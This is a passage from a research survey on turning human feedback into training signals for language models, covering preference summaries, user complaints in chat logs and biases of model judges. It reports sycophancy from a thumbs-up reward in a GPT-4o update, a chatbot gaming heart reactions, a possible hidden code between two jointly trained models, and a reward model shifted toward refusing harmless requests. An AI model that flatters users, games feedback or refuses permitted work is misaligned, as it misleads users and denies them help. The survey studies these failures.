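Clifford and colleagues had two models infer principles from the same PRISM comparisons. DeepSeek v3.1's list included showing an understanding of the user's concern and considering personal relationships, while GPT-4o-mini's included practical cash-flow advice and detailed cleaning steps. The lists predicted 65.7% and 66.0% of held-out choices, respectively. The pair was picked as an example because the scores were so close, but it shows that different principles can predict choices about equally well in practice, not only in theory, and that testing on held-out choices doesn't remove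 this ambiguity.

The difference matters when the text is used on new kinds of requests. In Community Alignment, one of the data sets that Movva and colleagues studied, emphasizing sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points. The examples suggest that this happened because sustainability had nothing to do with the questions. A translator might instead conclude that the annotators dislike environmentalism, although 75% of them placed themselves in the political center or on the left. Both explanations predict the same choices in this data set, but a reward based on a dislike of environmentalism would penalize the answer needed by someone who asks how to make a house more energy-efficient.

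Some data sets include people's own reasons for their choices, so researchers can check inferred reasons against them. Movva and colleagues compared 5,000 written explanations with the features active in the same pairs. At least one of four active features matched the explanation in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for features picked at random from the inactive ones. That is well above chance, but 40% of cases failed even this generous test. Some may have failed because the annotators' explanations were often brief and people aren't always good at saying why they chose something.

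In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter comparison of 19 language models' reasons with human ones. GPT-5 split each human explanation into separate points. Each model then chose between the two answers and listed its five main reasons, each of which could match only one human point. Even the best models recovered only about 40% of the human points.

In one case, a user wanted advertisements of no more than 100 characters for a product called Tips. The human expert preferred the second answer because the first exceeded the limit and left out the product's name. OpenAI's o3 identified both faults. The smaller o3-mini chose the same answer, but because of its emojis and a heading that labeled the advertisements as having fewer than 100 characters. A policy trained on o3-mini's judgments could learn to add the heading and ignore the limit.

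The 40% figure doesn't show that the models should have found all the remaining human points, since a second expert might also have listed different reasons. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a judge only for correct choices, its reasons matched human reasons less well. Also rewarding it for human-like reasons reversed the decline and raised the match from 25% to 37%. PLUS also rewards only correct predictions, so its summaries could drift in the same way, although summarizing a person differs from explaining one choice.

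A likely cause is that a comparison has only two possible outcomes, so a judge with a bad reason is still right about half the time. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), contrasts this with mathematics, where bad reasoning rarely leads to the right number. When the models compared answers, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's came with flawed critiques. In the paper's example, a judge wrongly states that two answers about the French Revolution are both accurate, then picks the better one for its structure.

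Prediction is still a useful test. A summary that can't predict anything is probably a poor translation, and one that still predicts choices after the topic changes has passed a harder test. But prediction doesn't measure whether the person agrees with the summary, so Wojtowicz and colleagues recorded both how well their models predicted held-out choices and which summaries participants preferred.

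### Wording that only two models understand

Joint training could also lead PLUS to encode preferences in ways a human reader would miss, because the summarizer earns reward whenever the reward model predicts correctly. On P-2, the summary has to convey only whether the user cares about helpfulness or honesty. If every summary for one group began with "The user" and every summary for the other with "Preferences", the reward model could learn to use the opening words and ignore the rest. Reading the remaining text would then not explain the prediction, and editing it would not change the prediction.

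PLUS penalizes the summarizer for moving too far from its original way of writing, which makes the summaries less likely to turn into a code. Nam and colleagues found that a much weaker penalty worked better on Pets and PRISM, so there was some tradeoff between ordinary language and accuracy.

GPT-4o took no part in the training but still improved with the summaries, which is evidence against a purely private code. But this test used PRISM, where training the summarizer had added only 1.6 points for known users. Training added almost ten points on P-2, so a code could have contributed most there. Giving GPT-4o summaries of the P-2 users from both the trained and untrained summarizer would help test this. If the trained summarizer's advantage disappeared with GPT-4o, that would mean much of the gain had come from wording that only the summarizer and its original reader understood.

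Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) provide this kind of comparison for another system in *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization*. They propose recording preferences as text, which a user could carry from one service to another, unlike the lists of numbers that most recommendation systems use. Their summarizer, AlignXplore+, starts from the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B. Its reward is the probability that a separate model, given the summary, assigns to the user's actual choice. That model doesn't learn along with the summarizer, so the two can't develop a shared code, but the summarizer could still adapt to the other model's quirks.

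Liu and colleagues then gave the summaries to two other models. The table compares these summaries with ones Qwen3-8B wrote before this training, on the task of choosing the response a user would prefer.

| Reader | Data | Untrained summaries | Trained summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Seen in training | 60.5% | 73.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Seen in training | 52.2% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | New data sets | 67.8% | 69.3% |
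| GPT-OSS-20B | New data sets | 73.6% | 75.7% |

Most of what the summarizer learned was therefore not specific to one reader. The gains were much smaller on new data sets, so summarizing skill transferred better between models than between kinds of data.

Moving a summary between domains worked in only one direction. Summaries of people's choices in conversations correctly predicted their choice of news articles 74.9% of the time, compared with 57.9% for untrained summaries. Summaries of news choices correctly predicted which conversational responses people preferred 51.1% of the time, almost chance. Liu and colleagues had to simulate these transfers by combining existing data sets, so real users who switch between services may be harder or easier to predict.

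Their results also suggest roughly when a summary loses information. On MovieLens, a dataset of film preferences, the same reader predicted 88.6% of choices from the raw history and 75.8% from the summary. On a test of preferred writing style, its accuracy rose from 42.3% with the raw history to 86.3% with the summary. A short description can capture a writing style, but apparently not everything a list of films reveals about someone's taste.

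If a description of a person's preferences also helps another model predict their choices, its wording isn't specific to one pair of models. The description could still be false, because models trained on similar text can make the same wrong assumption about a person. Models also sometimes interpret the same words differently. When Clifford and colleagues gave two different models the same principle and both considered it relevant, the models agreed on the better answer 72% of the time, compared with 81% when a single model was asked twice.

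### One description for many people

A single description of a group's preferences can predict choices well overall and still be wrong for some members. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered an answer's chance of winning by 48 points, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs. If people always chose according to this preference, the principle "use lists" would predict 82% of choices correctly and get every choice by the other 18% of annotators wrong. Average accuracy doesn't show that the errors all fall on the same people, so it needs to be broken down by person or group.

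Combining data sets can hide disagreements too. Flippant jokes raised an answer's chance of being preferred on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. Anyone writing one list of principles for all three would have to favor such jokes, oppose them, or leave humor out.

Movva and colleagues tried using one description for everyone and adjusting only how strongly each annotator felt about paragraphs and lists. They did not personalize political or other value-laden preferences, to avoid creating echo chambers. With 16 conversations per annotator, this improved predictions of that person's other choices by up to 1.1%. The gain is small, but people can see exactly what the system has learned about them.

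## Evidence from real conversations: user feedback as a training signal

The people in the PRISM data set knew that researchers wanted their ratings, but most people who use a chatbot just want an answer. They complain about a bad one to get a better one, as the parent did with the slime recipe. The complaint stays in the log, so a language model can translate it into training data later, and researchers don't have to pay anyone to label it.

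Much of this research uses WildChat, a data set of more than a million conversations between ChatGPT and people who received free access in exchange for sharing their logs. Usually, a model finds the messages that contain feedback, classifies them, decides whether they should affect answers to other people, and uses them to produce a revised answer, a preference pair or a reward.

### Finding the feedback

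Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give a model the whole conversation and ask it to list every message that fits one of five patterns: the user repeats or rephrases the request, points out a mistake and corrects it, points out a mistake without correcting it, asks whether the answer is right, or expresses satisfaction. The model should skip other messages, such as new questions.

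How much feedback a model finds depends heavily on how feedback is defined. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu et al., 2025) used GPT-4o to sort the messages in WildChat. About 36% of follow-up messages were new attempts at the same request with some feedback, a category that includes adding a detail to the request. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi et al., 2026) used another model and a narrower definition on the same data set, and classified 17% of follow-up messages as negative, 1% as positive and 82% as neutral.

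Automatic detection also makes many mistakes. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) hand-labeled 109 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a dataset from a site where people compare chatbots. GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages they had marked as feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback. Newer models may well do better. When Peng and colleagues checked 200 classifications by gpt-oss-120b, most of the positive and negative labels were right.

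A user's reaction can be a poor guide to the quality of an answer even when the reaction is correctly identified. Liu and colleagues found that prompts followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average, because some users praised the model for answering requests it should have refused. Peng and colleagues found the opposite problem, in which users complained about justified refusals. They used gpt-oss-120b to find such complaints and correct 572 labels in a data set of about 186,000.

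Those few labels replaced the reward model's strong bias against refusing with a weaker bias toward refusing. When a request was unsafe, the model correctly scored a refusal higher in 90.4% of tests, compared with 28.5% without the corrections. But when a request was harmless, it correctly scored the helpful answer higher in only 72.0% of tests, down from 97.0%.

### Deciding who else the feedback applies to

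In an example from Don-Yehiya and colleagues, a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. This feedback is useful for that user, but a model that learned it as a general rule would give a vegan recipe to everyone who asked for pasta. The researchers therefore used Gemini-3-Flash to check whether each piece of feedback would improve the answer for anyone who asked the same question, and kept the 47.9% that passed. A person who reviewed 165 of these decisions agreed with 86% and lacked the expertise to judge another 7%.

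Their prompt tells the model to reject feedback that is a matter of taste, such as "Make it shorter", or specific to one user's situation. The model would therefore reject the parent's "too long". The question about the three-year-old is harder to classify, because the prompt treats missing safety information as relevant but a user's own circumstances as irrelevant.

*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes SLIFT, a method that first splits a user's message into separate points. A point is a Fix if every fully valid answer to the original request must satisfy it, and a Spec if it only narrows the choice among valid answers. Anything that gives no reliable direction is Null. Fixes change the model's default behavior, while Specs train a second component that takes the default answer as input and determines whether to refine it.

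Under this scheme, a general safety warning might count as a Fix and advice about three-year-olds as a Spec. But the distinction depends on what the model treats as required in a valid slime recipe, and the parent never said what was required.

### From a complaint to a preference pair

Jin and colleagues call their method Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction, or RLHI. One version works as follows:

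1. A language model summarizes each user's past conversations as a persona p, for instance that the user likes numbers and concrete evidence.
2. For each message with feedback, the model rewrites the answer that came before it, taking the feedback into account.
3. The rewrite y⁺ and the earlier answer y⁻ form a preference pair, with the rewrite marked as better.
4. A reward model scores both answers in light of the persona. The researchers discard the pair if the rewrite scores lower, and a second filter removes pairs of low overall quality.
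5. The policy trains on the remaining pairs.

The last step uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the pairs themselves instead of first fitting a reward model to them. For a conversation x, the loss is

L = −log σ(β [log(π(y⁺ | x, p) / π₀(y⁺ | x, p)) − log(π(y⁻ | x, p) / π₀(y⁻ | x, p))]),

where π is the probability that the policy gives an answer and π₀ is the probability under a frozen copy from before training. This is the Bradley–Terry loss with β log(π / π₀) in place of the reward, and β controls how sharply the policy responds to the preferences. Both ratios start at 1, so the loss starts at log 2, or about 0.69. It falls as the policy makes the rewrite more likely relative to the earlier answer.

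Many requests get no feedback. For each of these, a second version of RLHI generates 64 answers, scores them with the reward model and the persona, and pairs the best with the worst.

Jin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, and tested it on later conversations from 100 WildChat users. They used OpenAI's o3 to predict, from each user's history, whether that user would prefer Llama's answer or ChatGPT's original one.

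| Training | Preferred to ChatGPT's answer |
|---|---|
| None | 32.5% |
| Rewrites made without the feedback | 46.3% |
| Rewrites made with the feedback | 52.0% |
| Reward model without the persona | 47.9% |
| Reward model with the persona | 51.3% |

Most of the improvement came from rewriting answers without users' feedback, which gained 13.8 points. Using the feedback added another 5.7. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test without user histories, the feedback added only half a point. In a ten-person study, participants preferred the trained models' answers to the untrained model's about 73% of the time, but this doesn't separate the effect of the feedback from that of the rest of the training.

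The filters made a bigger difference. In a separate comparison, RLHI raised the score on the user test by 23.4 points with the filters and by only 2.5 without them. With the filters, a user's complaint affects training only if a reward model trained on other people's preferences rates the rewrite as no worse.

To avoid training on ChatGPT's output, Jin and colleagues kept the users' messages but had Llama write new answers between them. In each pair, the answer marked as worse is therefore Llama's, although the user was complaining about ChatGPT's.

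### Learning from the next message directly

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without rewrites, pairs and a reward model. Their method, SDPO, asks how likely each word of an answer would have been if the model had already seen the user's next message. For a conversation x, an answer y and a next message o, the training signal for the i-th word or word fragment is

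Aᵢ = log [π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier words) / π(yᵢ | x, earlier words)].

In one example, a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, gets "YES, water is wet", and objects that the answer should have been only yes or no. Given that objection, the model assigns the extra words a lower probability. If a word's probability falls from 0.4 to 0.1, its training signal is log(0.1/0.4), or about −1.39, and training makes the model less likely to use the word in that context. If the user's next message is on an unrelated topic, the probabilities barely change, so the message has almost no effect on training.

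Training Qwen3-8B on 14,000 conversations that another model had selected for signs of feedback raised its AlpacaEval 2.0 score from 49.3% to 51.9%. Training it instead on 14,000 random WildChat conversations raised that score to 50.7%, but its score on a test of hard math and coding prompts fell slightly, from 14.0% to 13.4%.

In SDPO, the policy itself translates user feedback into a training signal, without writing down its interpretation. A researcher can see which words the feedback made less likely, but not whether the model interpreted the objection as a rule about yes-or-no questions or as a general preference for short answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that the method can't distinguish a helpful correction from an attempt to push the model toward unsafe behavior.

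### Two studies that disagree

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of a complaint helps training, beyond the fact that someone complained. For each request whose answer had drawn a complaint, GPT-4o-mini wrote two new answers, one from the request alone and one from the request, the old answer and the complaint. The researchers then trained two small models on 20,000 answers of one kind or the other. GPT-4 scored the models' answers on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions, and on part of WildBench, whose questions come from real users and are about five times as long.

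| Logs and trained model | MT-Bench, request only | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, request only | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna-7B | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| LMSYS, Mistral-7B | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, Vicuna-7B | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral-7B | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint helped in three of four cases on the short questions and hurt in all four on the long ones. In direct comparisons on the LMSYS data, a reward model preferred the answer that used the complaint only 19% of the time. This rose to 48%, still no better than chance, when the reward model was also given the complaint.

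Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the feedback was useful but that the evaluations failed to detect its usefulness. To know for certain what was wrong with an answer, they had Gemini-3-Flash plant errors in answers to 500 hard questions, mostly about code and math. It swapped cause and effect, replaced a name or number, reversed a logical condition, or left out something essential. In one example, it removed the word that limited a delete command to inactive accounts, so the command would delete every account. The model also wrote a short user complaint explaining how to fix each error.

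Two models then revised the faulty answers with and without the complaint. The researchers repeated this with 1,000 real complaints, using only those that Gemini had judged relevant to everyone. A stronger model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, checked whether each revision had fixed the problem. In a separate test, it compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint. The last column covers only cases where the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem and the one made without it didn't.

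| Answers and revising model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge preferred the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, Gemini-3-Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Planted errors, Qwen3-8B | 49.2% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| Real complaints, Gemini-3-Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real complaints, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

Feedback helped both models repair answers. Just telling Qwen3-8B that an answer was wrong raised its repair rate on planted errors by about 10 points, while explaining the fix raised it by about 32. But an evaluation based only on the judge's preferences would have missed much of this benefit.

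This could explain why the reward model used by Liu and colleagues so rarely preferred answers that took the complaint into account. It can't easily explain their training results, since GPT-4 scored both benchmarks and gave higher scores on one and lower on the other. A more likely cause is that they trained on all the complaints, including those that applied only to one user. A model trained on the plain request for pasta paired with a vegan recipe learns to add requirements nobody has stated. Liu and colleagues similarly suggest that learning to guess unspoken wishes may make a model follow clear instructions less closely. WildBench has more of these clear instructions than the other benchmark.

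Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed about half of the real complaints for being too personal, but they only revised individual answers and didn't train a model on the results. Repeating the training experiment with their filter would test this explanation.

### Why a judge can miss a repair

When the planted error was the only difference between two answers, the judge chose the original over the faulty copy at least 96.6% of the time for every type of error. But two full revisions differ in many ways, so the judge has to find the remaining error by itself to choose correctly. If it can't, both answers look equally sound, and it has to choose on some other basis, such as style.

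A model that couldn't find an error while revising an answer is likely to miss it again when judging revisions. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested this by having Gemini-3-Flash judge pairs of revisions by Qwen3-8B, only one of which fixed the error. Gemini chose correctly 87.7% of the time for errors it had fixed without feedback and 72.2% for errors it had needed feedback to fix. Some errors may be harder for any model, so this doesn't prove that the two failures have the same cause, but the judge was still less reliable on the errors where feedback was most useful.

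That still doesn't explain the 34%, because a judge that missed every error and guessed would be right half the time. This judge must have favored something about the unrepaired answers. Revisions made without feedback contained relatively more changes to tone and formatting, and language model judges often reward polish. A judge that noticed a third of the errors and otherwise always picked the unrepaired answer for its polish would be right about 33% of the time.

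The figures for real complaints have a serious weakness, however, because they depend on Gemini-3.1-Pro's verdicts on which revisions fixed the problem. The researchers compared samples of those verdicts with human ones using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for real complaints. Kappa can be low when most cases have the same verdict, and this sample had only 63 cases. But some answers counted as repaired probably weren't, and a judge that preferred the other answer in those cases may have been right.

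The 54.6% for planted errors is more reliable, but the model that planted the errors also wrote the complaints, which made them unusually precise.

The same weakness could affect training. RLHI discards a rewrite if the reward model scores it below the earlier answer. If the reward model can't recognize a repair, the filter may discard the complaints that contain the most new information.

### Thumbs and hearts without interpretation

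One alternative is to use people's reactions directly as a reward, without a language model to interpret them. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

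OpenAI believes that the update's combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer three points higher. If the main signal has a weight of 0.9 and the thumbs signal 0.1, the honest answer scores 0.6 higher overall. If the weights change to 0.7 and 0.3, the flattering answer scores 0.2 higher, although neither signal has changed.

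Testing didn't stop the release. Automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions. The company later wrote that it was "our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

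The case doesn't show how much of the change came from the thumbs data, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent information. OpenAI also described its explanation as an early assessment. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations in which a chatbot might distort users' beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. When users rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this, they gave a thumbs-up more often than average.

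Meta used heart reactions in its chatbot in much the same way. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which answers would get a heart. About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages got one, often at the end of a friendly conversation. Including this prediction in the reward increased heart reactions by up to 28% in tests with real users. When the researchers gave the prediction too much weight, the chatbot kept adding lines like "Bye! Sending Love!", apparently because it had learned when people leave hearts rather than what makes an answer good.

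A language model might have recognized a heart on a goodbye message as a friendly gesture, but it would still have had to guess whether a user gave a thumbs-up because the response was accurate or because it was flattering.

### What silence means

Most answers get no reaction at all. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, examine this problem using the example of a user who copies an answer. In their model, the log shows a copy only if the user likes the answer and is also inclined to act. If q is the probability of the first and t the probability of the second, and the two are independent, the probability that a user liked an answer they didn't copy is

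q(1 − t) / (1 − qt).

Suppose users like 80% of answers to both factual questions and casual remarks, and never copy an answer they dislike. If they copy 90% of the factual answers they like, because they often want to save them, then they liked 29% of the factual answers they didn't copy. If they copy only 5% of the casual replies they like, they liked 79% of the ones they didn't copy. A reward model that treated every uncopied answer as bad would learn to penalize casual conversation, even though users liked it just as much.

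Wang and colleagues train one model to estimate q and another to estimate t, and they prove that the method is unbiased if the resulting probabilities are correct. But the log records only how often people copy, which is q times t. A copy rate of 40% could mean that users like 80% of the answers and copy half of those, or that they like half and copy 80% of those, so the method needs further assumptions about how people behave. For the experiments, the researchers simulated silence by taking data sets with explicit ratings and hiding some of the ratings according to probabilities they had chosen.

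Mouse movements and gaze can help reveal the preferences of users who write nothing. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements of 59 paid participants and used their webcams to estimate where they were looking. These data raised a reward model's accuracy at predicting the participants' preferences from 55% to 64%. The gain is useful, but a long look at a paragraph may mean that the reader is interested or confused.

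Some problems draw no complaint in a log because the user never notices them. Someone who runs the faulty delete command will soon discover the mistake, but a parent who is wrongly told that a slime recipe is safe may believe it and thank the chatbot.

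## Controlled tests of what the model misreads or adds

Controlled tests can reveal mistakes that users don't notice, because researchers decide what the model sees. They can hold the human evidence fixed, change one thing that should make no difference, and check whether the translation changes. With the complaint about slime, for example, they could add that the parent works as a nurse. The parent's job doesn't affect how long the recipe should be, so any new judgment about length must come from the model. Researchers can also give the model very little evidence and count the claims that go beyond it.

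### Three facts and an imaginary apartment

*The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) counted such claims for 150 fictional users. Each user had a profile of 15 attributes, but the twelve models tested saw only three statements. One user mentioned a software job in Seattle, a rock climbing trip, and a cat that knocked over a cup of coffee. The models then did six tasks for each user, such as choosing a birthday gift, writing a dating profile and describing the user's home. Claude Opus 4.7, which was not one of the twelve, extracted 143,616 claims about the users and sorted them into four classes.

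| Class | Basis for the claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | The user's own words | Enjoys rock climbing |
| Reasonable | One common-sense step from those words | May be a night owl, after watching anime until 4 a.m. |
| Stereotype | An association with a group | Has a modern apartment, as a software engineer |
| Fabricated | None | Wants to meet someone adventurous |

The last two classes count as over-inference. They made up 41.6% of claims on average, ranging from 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for Qwen3-8B. Outright invention was about three times as common as stereotyping. A person independently labeled 400 of the claims and agreed with Claude on whether they were over-inference 95% of the time.

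Sun and colleagues also divided the users into three equal groups. One group fit common expectations about their jobs, one defied them (for example, a male kindergarten teacher who lifts weights competitively), and one was neutral.

| Users | Stereotype | Fabricated | Total over-inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical | 12.7% | 32.1% | 44.8% |
| Counter-stereotypical | 7.6% | 29.4% | 37.0% |
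| Neutral | 12.0% | 31.8% | 43.9% |

The models never saw the full profiles, so the lower rate for counter-stereotypical users probably comes from the content of the three statements. A teacher who mentions a 500-pound deadlift has already contradicted the stereotype. If he had mentioned only his job, the model would have had no reason to treat him differently from any other teacher. The lower rate therefore doesn't show that models understand unusual people better.

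These rates probably overstate the problem for a translator, because some of the tasks invite invention. Over-inference reached 57.8% when models described a home they knew nothing about, compared with 27.0% when they chose a gift. When Sun and colleagues asked the models only to list what they could infer, Claude judged 0.7% to 4.6% of the inferences incorrect. Asking for a preference summary is more like asking for such a list, although a summary meant to read like a portrait of someone may also encourage models to invent details.

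Invented details can also persist. In a small pilot with two users, models updated a stored profile over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's profiles grew from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes to 125, and it removed less than 1% per round. It kept "urban professional lifestyle" even after the user described visiting a big city for the first time. The models had instructions to keep earlier entries unless a new message contradicted them, which explains much of the growth but not this error. A reward model that uses such a profile can't separate the entries that came from the user from the invented ones. The study didn't train anything on the profiles, so it's unknown how much harm this does.

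Models can check their own claims for over-inference, but the results are misleading when used to compare models. Qwen3-8B classed only 13.0% of its claims as over-inference, although it had the highest rate according to Claude. Kimi K2.5 classed 58.2% of its own claims that way, compared with 43.1% according to Claude. Across the twelve models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.60, with a wide uncertainty interval (−0.90 to +0.06) because there were so few models. The two rates probably differ because some models label their claims more strictly than others. Within a single model, the self-check was moderately good at identifying the answers with the most over-inference, so an engineer could use it to decide which of that model's summaries to review first.

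### From one opinion to another

A model can also extend someone's real opinions to subjects they never mentioned. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) gave ChatGPT opinions on gun rights, abortion, diversity programs and vaccination that were typical of either Republican or Democratic voters, then asked it eight questions on other topics. Answers for the Republican persona referred more to the economy and local matters, while those for the Democratic persona referred more to democracy and global matters.

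The test was small, and ChatGPT's answers vary even without a persona. Political opinions also cluster, so such guesses will often be right. But a translator that wrote "prefers economic arguments" in a preference summary would be adding something the user hadn't said, and the user might be one of the many people whose opinions don't follow party lines.

Descriptions of people may also have little effect on the preferences a model simulates. Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026), in *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, used models to simulate the 2,073 participants in 29 real tests of website and app designs. The participants simulated by GPT-4.1 had the same favorite as the real ones in 53% of 78 tasks, and those simulated by GPT-5.2 did in 65%. Giving the models more or less information about the participants made little difference, which suggests that the simulated preferences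 came mostly from the models.

### Closer to the group, further from the person

Giving a model someone's demographic group can improve its predictions on average while making them worse for some individuals. Suppose three people in the same group rate a statement 2, 5 and 8 on a ten-point scale. Without any information about them, a model predicts 9 for everyone, so its errors are 7, 4 and 1, an average of 4. Given their demographic profile, it predicts the group's average of 5 for everyone, so its errors are 3, 0 and 3, an average of 2. But the model still doesn't distinguish between the three people, and its error for the third has grown from 1 to 3.

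*Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for this pattern using 1,000 people's answers to 55 questions from the World Values Survey. Seven models predicted each person's answers, with or without a profile that included age, education and occupation. Accuracy was the correlation between predicted and actual answers, averaged over people. Profiles improved accuracy for five of the seven models. GPT-5.1's accuracy, for instance, rose from 0.584 to 0.613.

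The researchers also counted how often the model's predictions were closer to the center of a person's group than that person's real answers were. GPT-5.1's predictions were closer 80.8% of the time. Answers from another randomly chosen member of the group would be closer about 50% of the time.

But 50% is a questionable standard for a model. If a model is given only someone's age, education and job, the center of the group is a sensible guess, and a very good statistician's guesses would also be closer to the center than most people are. It is a mistake, though, to record such a guess as knowledge about the person. Qwen2.5-7B's result is harder to defend, because its predictions were closer to the center 69.4% of the time and the profile made them less accurate, lowering the correlation from 0.599 to 0.550.

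When Zhong and colleagues replaced the profiles with conversations, the average rate across models fell from 66.2% to 43.8%, which they interpret as a partial reversal of stereotyping. But GPT-5 had written the conversations from the same profiles, so by the data-processing inequality the conversations could not contain more information about a person's values than the profiles did. Accuracy also fell slightly for most models, so their predictions had moved away from the group without getting closer to the person. A test with 80 real PRISM conversations found a similar shift for three of four models, but it measured only how far the predictions were from the group.

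Psychological research cited by Zhong and colleagues has long shown that people also judge others by their group, so a human who wrote preference summaries from demographic profiles would probably make similar mistakes. But a single translator applies the same stereotype to every user, whereas many annotators would differ in theirs. Including demographic labels in the summary only when the user's request depends on them would reduce the risk. For example, the summary could mention the three-year-old when the user asks for a slime recipe but omit that detail when the user asks about a mortgage.

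### The order of the answers

A judge that compares two answers should reach the same verdict whichever it reads first. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges and measured how far the first answer's win rate was from 50%. The gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen3-8B. Frontier and reasoning models generally had smaller gaps than small models, but the related Gemini 2.5 Flash had a gap of 12.5 points.

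A judge can pick the first and second positions about equally often overall and still reverse many of its verdicts when the answers are swapped. Suppose it sees 100 pairs in both orders and, for 24 of them, picks the same position both times, so its preferred answer changes. If it picks the first position in all 24 pairs, the answer shown first wins 62% of the 200 comparisons. If it picks the first position in 12 pairs and the second in the other 12, that share is 50%, although order still decided the verdicts in all 24.

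In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), judges that had to pick a winner reversed their verdicts at rates ranging from 24% for GPT-OSS-120B to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Some reversals are noise, since *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that verdicts can change even when a judge sees the same input again. Others consistently favor one position. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the second position both times for 794 pairs of summaries and the first position both times for only one.

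Randomizing the order in a training pipeline turns this bias into noise, which more data can average out. But if the pipeline always showed the old answer first and the rewrite second, a judge like Claude Haiku 4.5 would approve many rewrites because of their position, and more data wouldn't correct this. Judging every pair in both orders and dropping those whose verdict changes is safer and seems to lose little useful data. For the four judges in *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), verdicts on such pairs were right only 47% to 51% of the time, compared with 60% to 69% for the other pairs.

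The order of options affects people too, so pollsters often rotate them in surveys. A judge that marks one answer at a time against a rubric avoids this problem.

### Length and confidence

Judges' preference for long answers can be mild. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), the longer answer won 53.7% of about 149,000 comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that corresponds to a lead of about 0.15 points, half the bias assumed in the earlier example. But the longer answers may also have been slightly better, so researchers would have to pad an answer without adding content to isolate the effect of length.

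Confidence is harder to isolate. RubricBench, for instance, mixes it with length and formatting. A cleaner test would present the same facts with and without phrases such as "I'm not sure". PRISM users tended to dislike definitive opinions, so a judge that rewarded confidence would misrepresent their preferences.

Human raters also have strong preferences about presentation. The Community Alignment annotators' preference for bullet points, for example, was much stronger than the length effect above. A judge with the same preference accurately reflects what those annotators chose, but it may be biased if the standard is what they would want from an answer after thinking about it.

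### Judges that favor their relatives

Some judges favor answers from models trained on the judges' own output. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a small student model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against each other.

The leakage score compares how two judges rate the same two students. Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student 60% of the wins and Gemini gives that student 40%. The average is 50%, so GPT-4o's figure is 20% above average in relative terms. Gemini's figure for its own student is also 60%, again 20% above average, so the leakage score is 20%.

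The actual score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6% with Mistral-7B as the student and 27.9% with Qwen-2.5-14B. The score for GPT-4o and Llama was close to zero. The score only measures differences between judges, so GPT-4o and Llama could both have overrated the same style and still scored near zero. A positive score also doesn't show which judge is biased.

The effect depended on how closely the judge was related to the model that produced the training data, and on how the student learned from that data.

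| Condition, with Mistral-7B as the student | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Judge wrote the training answers | 23.6% |
| Judge from the same series as the model that wrote them | 8.9% |
| Judge from an older series in the same family | 2.8% |
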